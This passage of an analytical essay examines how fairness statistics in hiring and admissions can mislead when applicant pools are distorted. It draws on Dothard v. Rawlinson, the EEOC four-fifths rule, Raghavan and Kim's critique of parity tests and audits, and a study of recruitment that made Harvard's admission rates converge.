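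Rawlinson argued that the limits had a disparate impact, meaning they applied to everyone but excluded far more women than men. The majority opinion, available on FindLaw, gives the national figures that the lower court relied on.

| Requirement | Women excluded | Men excluded |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 feet 2 inches | 33.29% | 1.28% |
| At least 120 pounds | 22.29% | 2.35% |
| Both | 41.13% | Under 1% |

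The last figure for men can't be right, because the weight limit alone excluded 2.35% of them. The majority noticed this and put the true figure between 2.35% and 3.63%, but considered the discrepancy too small to matter. Alabama's rule was in effect a classifier with two features. It accepted about 59% of women and 97% of men in the adult population, so the women's selection rate was about 0.6 times the men's.

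Alabama objected that Rawlinson had offered no figures on actual applicants. Justice Stewart, writing for the majority, replied that a plaintiff does not always need such figures. Applicants might not represent everyone who could have applied, since otherwise qualified people might not apply "because of a self-recognized inability to meet the very standards" that the plaintiff was challenging.

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men wanted the job and knew the limits. About 590 of the women and 970 of the men would meet the limits. If only those people applied, every applicant would pass, and an inspector who looked only at applicants would find perfect parity. The majority avoided this result by using something close to p, the population of everyone who could apply.

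The case differs from Horowitz and colleagues' model because anyone can check their own height and weight against a published minimum, so people decide individually whether to apply, and many women still do. The ruling supports the view that a requirement can distort the applicant pool, but it does not show that an employer can drive away a whole group.

Height and weight are also unusually easy to measure over p, because national statistics already covered both.

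The ruling helped women less than these figures suggest, because the Court upheld another Alabama rule that barred women from guard posts involving close contact with inmates in men's maximum-security prisons. Even without the height and weight limits, women could compete on equal terms for only about a quarter of the guard jobs.

### Justice White's objection

Justice White (1977), dissenting in *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, did not believe that women made up the same share of people interested in guarding Alabama's prisoners as they did of the population. He was also not convinced that the height and weight requirements would exclude a large percentage of the women who were seriously interested.

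Women's selection rate is the share of women who pass, and that share is the same whether 100 women want the job or 10,000, as long as their heights and weights are typical. The number of interested women does affect how many guards one would expect to be women. Women held only 12.9% of the posts while making up 36.89% of the state's labour force.

White's doubt about who those women were is harder to answer. Women who want to be prison guards may be taller and heavier than average. If so, the national figures exaggerate the effect of the limits. The limits would have to exclude about 22% of interested women, instead of 41%, for women's selection rate to reach four-fifths of men's. That is possible, and neither side offered evidence on it.

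The justices therefore disagreed mainly about who should supply the missing evidence. The majority let Rawlinson begin with population figures because the disparity was so large. Alabama could have responded with better data but did not. White accepted that a plaintiff could show that a requirement had distorted the applicant pool by deterring people, but he wanted Rawlinson to provide evidence that this had happened.

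A regulator enforcing parity on p would face the same choice. It could start from a broad population and leave it to the firm to justify a narrower one. The firm knows the most about the job, but it also has the most to gain from a narrow definition.

On the same day, the Court decided *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, in which the government had compared the share of black teachers in one district with the share in the surrounding area. White joined that decision with reservations. He found the comparison more plausible than the one in Rawlinson's case because people who already teach nearby are a reasonable stand-in for people who might apply to teach.

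Even so, he pointed to evidence that the district had recently hired a higher percentage of its black applicants than of its white ones. A measure based on applicants would have favoured the district, while the workforce comparison counted against it. One would expect both results if the district had deterred many black teachers from applying, but also if black teachers had preferred to work elsewhere.

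### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies issued joint guidelines on hiring tests. Under these guidelines, enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 1978). If a hiring procedure has an adverse impact, the employer is expected to show that it is valid for the job.

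The rule compares selection rates among applicants, but its drafters foresaw that an employer could affect who applies. A difference smaller than the rule's threshold may still count as adverse impact if the employer's actions "have discouraged applicants disproportionately on grounds of race, sex, or ethnic group". A difference larger than the threshold might not count if special recruiting has made the pool of minority or female candidates unlike the normal one. The agencies did not specify what to use instead when the pool is misleading.

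Under the guidelines, agencies should also look first at the whole hiring process, not at each step. This helps when the firm in the two-group example accepts 300 members of A at random and the best 300 members of B, because half of those accepted from A would fail the final test.

Suppose 100 ordinary members of A applied despite the poor odds. The firm would accept about 30 of them and hire about 15, while it would hire 285 of the 1,000 applicants from B. The hiring rates would be 15% and 28.5%, a ratio of 0.53, so the firm would fail the four-fifths test even though its classifier satisfied parity.

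The test works only if some members of A apply, because otherwise A has no selection rate to compare. Even with ten applicants from A, the firm would probably hire one or two, too few to distinguish bad selection from chance. The exception for discouraged applicants does not clearly cover the case where no one from A applies, because it concerns how agencies should treat a small difference between two rates. An employer could also argue that publishing accurate precision figures is not discouragement on grounds of race or sex.

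But if the groups were races or sexes, the firm would be choosing carefully among some people and drawing lots among others because of their race or sex. That is intentional discrimination, which the law prohibits without requiring any comparison of rates. The guidelines give less help to other groups, since they cover race, sex and ethnicity but not age or occupation.

### Why four-fifths is not a legal test

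Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that agencies meant the four-fifths ratio as a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to examine, and that courts have generally refused to treat it as decisive. It has never been the legal definition of fair hiring, though software developers often treat it as one.

A disparate impact case has up to three steps. The plaintiff usually begins with statistics showing that a practice screens out a protected group disproportionately. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory practice that would meet the same need. The ratio of selection rates matters mainly at the first step, and whether it is above or below four-fifths does not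 decide that step.

One reason is chance. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 0.67. One firm had 100 applicants of each sex, and the other had ten of each. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have pointed to discrimination against men instead. Courts therefore also ask whether a difference is statistically significant, but significance depends heavily on the number of applicants, which deterrence reduces.

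The federal government has meanwhile been dismantling the guidelines. In July 2026, OPM, the government's personnel office, removed references to them from its own hiring regulations. It cited a June 9 Justice Department opinion that the guidelines were unlawful and unconstitutional because they encouraged employers to consider race.

The EEOC's withdrawal was still pending in October 2026. By then the agency had sent its proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In July, the law firm Ogletree had reported that the official timetable projected final action on the interpretive parts of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027.

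Rescission would remove the instruction for federal agencies to consider whether an employer discouraged people from applying. It would not repeal Title VII's disparate impact provisions, and most disparate impact law came from private lawsuits anyway.

### Testing a model before anyone applies

Courts look back at what happened to real applicants, but developers who test a model before using it have to guess who will apply. Raghavan and Kim warn that a model that selects groups at equal rates in New York may not do so in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later.

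Raghavan and Kim also write that, after building a model, developers often compare its selection rates across groups. If they find significant differences, they remove the data that contribute to them, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. Firms present this as a good-faith effort to avoid discrimination, though Raghavan and Kim suspect that firms also want to avoid lawsuits.

Of the documented practices, this is the closest to the strategic learner, because firms shape the model to satisfy the test, though on a fixed dataset. Raghavan and Kim do not describe any firm that predicts how people will respond to a model and uses that prediction to keep a group away.

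A firm that chooses its own test data can raise its measured selection ratio more simply, by adding qualified members of the group with the lower selection rate. In the two-group example, accurate screening accepts 50% of A and 30% of B, a ratio of 0.6, and it accepts 95% of B's qualified members. Adding 190 more qualified members of B to the test data would raise B's measured selection rate to just over 40% and the ratio to just over 0.8. The classifier and its effect on real applicants would not change.

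Raghavan and Kim warn about this kind of data selection, and about firms choosing small datasets so that differences don't reach statistical significance. The warning applies to parity on p because a firm that assembles the sample representing p can change that sample.

A regulator could stop this by collecting the data itself, but that may not be feasible. The data must contain exactly the inputs the model uses, so a regulator checking a model that scores recorded interviews would need recordings. Because different firms use different inputs, the regulator might need a new dataset for each model.

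Sometimes there is no applicant pool. Raghavan and Kim give the example of an algorithm that searches a job platform and recommends the ten best profiles to a recruiter. An auditor could define the pool as everyone on the platform, people in the same industry, or only people with suitable qualifications. Suppose the algorithm recommends six men and four women from a platform with equal numbers of each. The women's recommendation rate is 0.67 times the men's. If the auditor counts only people in the industry, and 70% of them are men, the same recommendations give women a rate 1.56 times the men's.

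### What an audit can miss

A New York City ordinance requires an audit of hiring algorithms before employers use them. An audit that covers only candidates whom a tool has assessed will miss everyone who decided not to apply.

Leaving small groups out of an audit, a sensible precaution against small samples, can make this worse, because the more effectively a firm deters a group, the more likely the group is to be left out. Suppose an auditor may omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The firm in the two-group example accepts everyone in A to drive the group away, but 20 of its members apply anyway, along with all 1,000 members of B. Selection rates are 100% in A and 30% in B, which would fail a four-fifths test. But the 20 people from A are only 1.96% of the candidates, so the auditor can omit them and examine only B.

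An auditor could guard against this by reporting each group's share of the candidates alongside its share of the relevant workforce. A large shortfall would not prove deterrence, for the reasons White gave, but the auditor would know where to investigate.

Raghavan and Kim propose going beyond selection rates to check for "differential validity", their term for a difference in a model's accuracy between groups. An auditor can usually do this before a firm uses the model, because the training data usually contain outcomes as well as predictions.

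Their proposal would help expose a firm that selects at random from one group. When the firm picks 300 members of A at random, its predictions are right for 50% of A and 97% of B. When it picks the best 300 in each group, they are right for 75% of A and 97% of B. An honest firm also shows a large gap, because its information about A is worse, so the gap alone does not show an intention to exclude. But an auditor could ask why the firm was not using the more accurate classifier, which has the same selection rates.

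This check depends on accurate outcomes for people in every group, which the firm may not have, especially if A has already stopped applying.

### Equal admission rates at Harvard

Growth in an applicant pool can also be misleading. In *Recruit to Reject?*, Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom (2022) studied records made public during a lawsuit over Harvard's use of race in admissions. The African American share of applicants had stayed between 4.5% and 6.4% for 28 years. It then rose from 6.4% for the class due to graduate in 2008 to 10.1% for the class of 2012, an increase of almost 57% by their estimate, while the African American share of those admitted barely changed.

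Many of the new applicants had low test scores. The average score of African American applicants on the SAT, a standardised admissions test, fell by 33 points on an 800-point scale between the classes of 2009 and 2013. Harvard admitted almost nobody who scored below 550 in mathematics. The number of African American applicants with such scores rose from about 300 to nearly 800 over the same period.

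The additional rejections brought the groups' overall admission rates together.

| | Class of 2009 | Class of 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| African American admission rate | 12.9% | 6.2% |
| Asian American admission rate | 7.7% | 6.0% |
| African American rate relative to Asian American rate | 1.67 | 1.03 |
| Same comparison, SAT mathematics above 740 | 4.46 | 4.65 |

In Harvard's class of 2009, the lower of the admission rates for African American and Asian American applicants was about 60% of the higher one. By the class of 2016, it was 97%. Yet among applicants with the highest mathematics scores, African Americans were still more than four times as likely to be admitted as Asian Americans. Harvard considers much more than mathematics scores, so this comparison does not establish how it would have treated two applicants who differed only in race. It does show that the overall rates could converge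 without a similar change among high scorers.

If a university admits 129 of 1,000 applicants from a group, the group's admission rate is 12.9%. If another 1,080 members of the group apply and the university rejects them all, the rate falls to 6.2%, even though the same 129 people get in.

Parity on p is not vulnerable to this, because persuading people to apply does not change who could have applied. The measure that counts non-applicants is not vulnerable either, because a rejected applicant counts the same as someone who does not apply. This is evidence in favour of both measures.

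The four-fifths guidelines, which apply to employers and not to admissions, let an employer explain a large difference in selection rates by showing that special recruiting made its applicant pool unusual. They do not cover the opposite case, in which special recruiting makes the difference look small.

### Why the pool grew

Arcidiacono and colleagues attribute much of the growth to recruitment. Harvard buys the names of students who have taken standardised tests and contacts those above certain scores, mainly by email and social media. For the class of 2017, it generally contacted African American, Hispanic and Native American students who scored at least the equivalent of 1100 out of 1600 on a preliminary test. The usual minimum for white and Asian American men was 1380.

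Nearly 40% of African American applicants to Harvard's classes of 2014 to 2019 were in the bottom tenth of all applicants on an index of grades and test scores. This excludes recruited athletes and applicants with family or other connections to Harvard. Harvard admitted 0.03% of the roughly 5,900 African American applicants in that bottom tenth.

The evidence on what caused the earlier surge is less direct. No available document gives the minimum scores that Harvard used for the classes of 2008 to 2012. The minimum scores are known from the class of 2014 onward, and applications from lower-scoring African American students dropped suddenly for that class. Partly for this reason, the researchers infer that Harvard had been contacting such students before then. But Harvard also started a large financial aid programme in 2004, and before the class of 2012 applied, it extended the aid to more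 families and ended early admission. These changes could also have attracted applicants.

Harvard's intentions are even harder to establish. Arcidiacono and colleagues note that more applications lower a university's admission rate, which can raise its prestige, but that recruiting widely can also help diversify a class. A Harvard committee said the university did not want a large pool for its own sake, and that recruiting students with little chance of admission would mostly lead to disappointment. The researchers describe the convergence in admission rates as a by-product of recruitment and do not show that Harvard aimed for it.

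Arcidiacono was an expert witness for Students for Fair Admissions, the organisation suing Harvard, and Kinsler was a consultant for it. They state that the organisation did not fund their paper, which relies only on public records from the case, so other researchers can check the figures. Their involvement in the lawsuit is a better reason for caution about their account of Harvard's motives than about the admission rates.

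The applicants also behaved differently from the candidates in Horowitz and colleagues' model. Thousands of students paid fees and wrote essays for almost no chance of admission, some after Harvard had told them their scores made admission possible. Publishing each group's admission rate would not have helped them much, because the rate was about 6% for African American applicants overall but 0.03% for those in the bottom tenth. Arcidiacono and colleagues cite a study by Mulhern in which students who received personalised information about their chances changed where they applied, preferring colleges that were reasonably likely to admit them.
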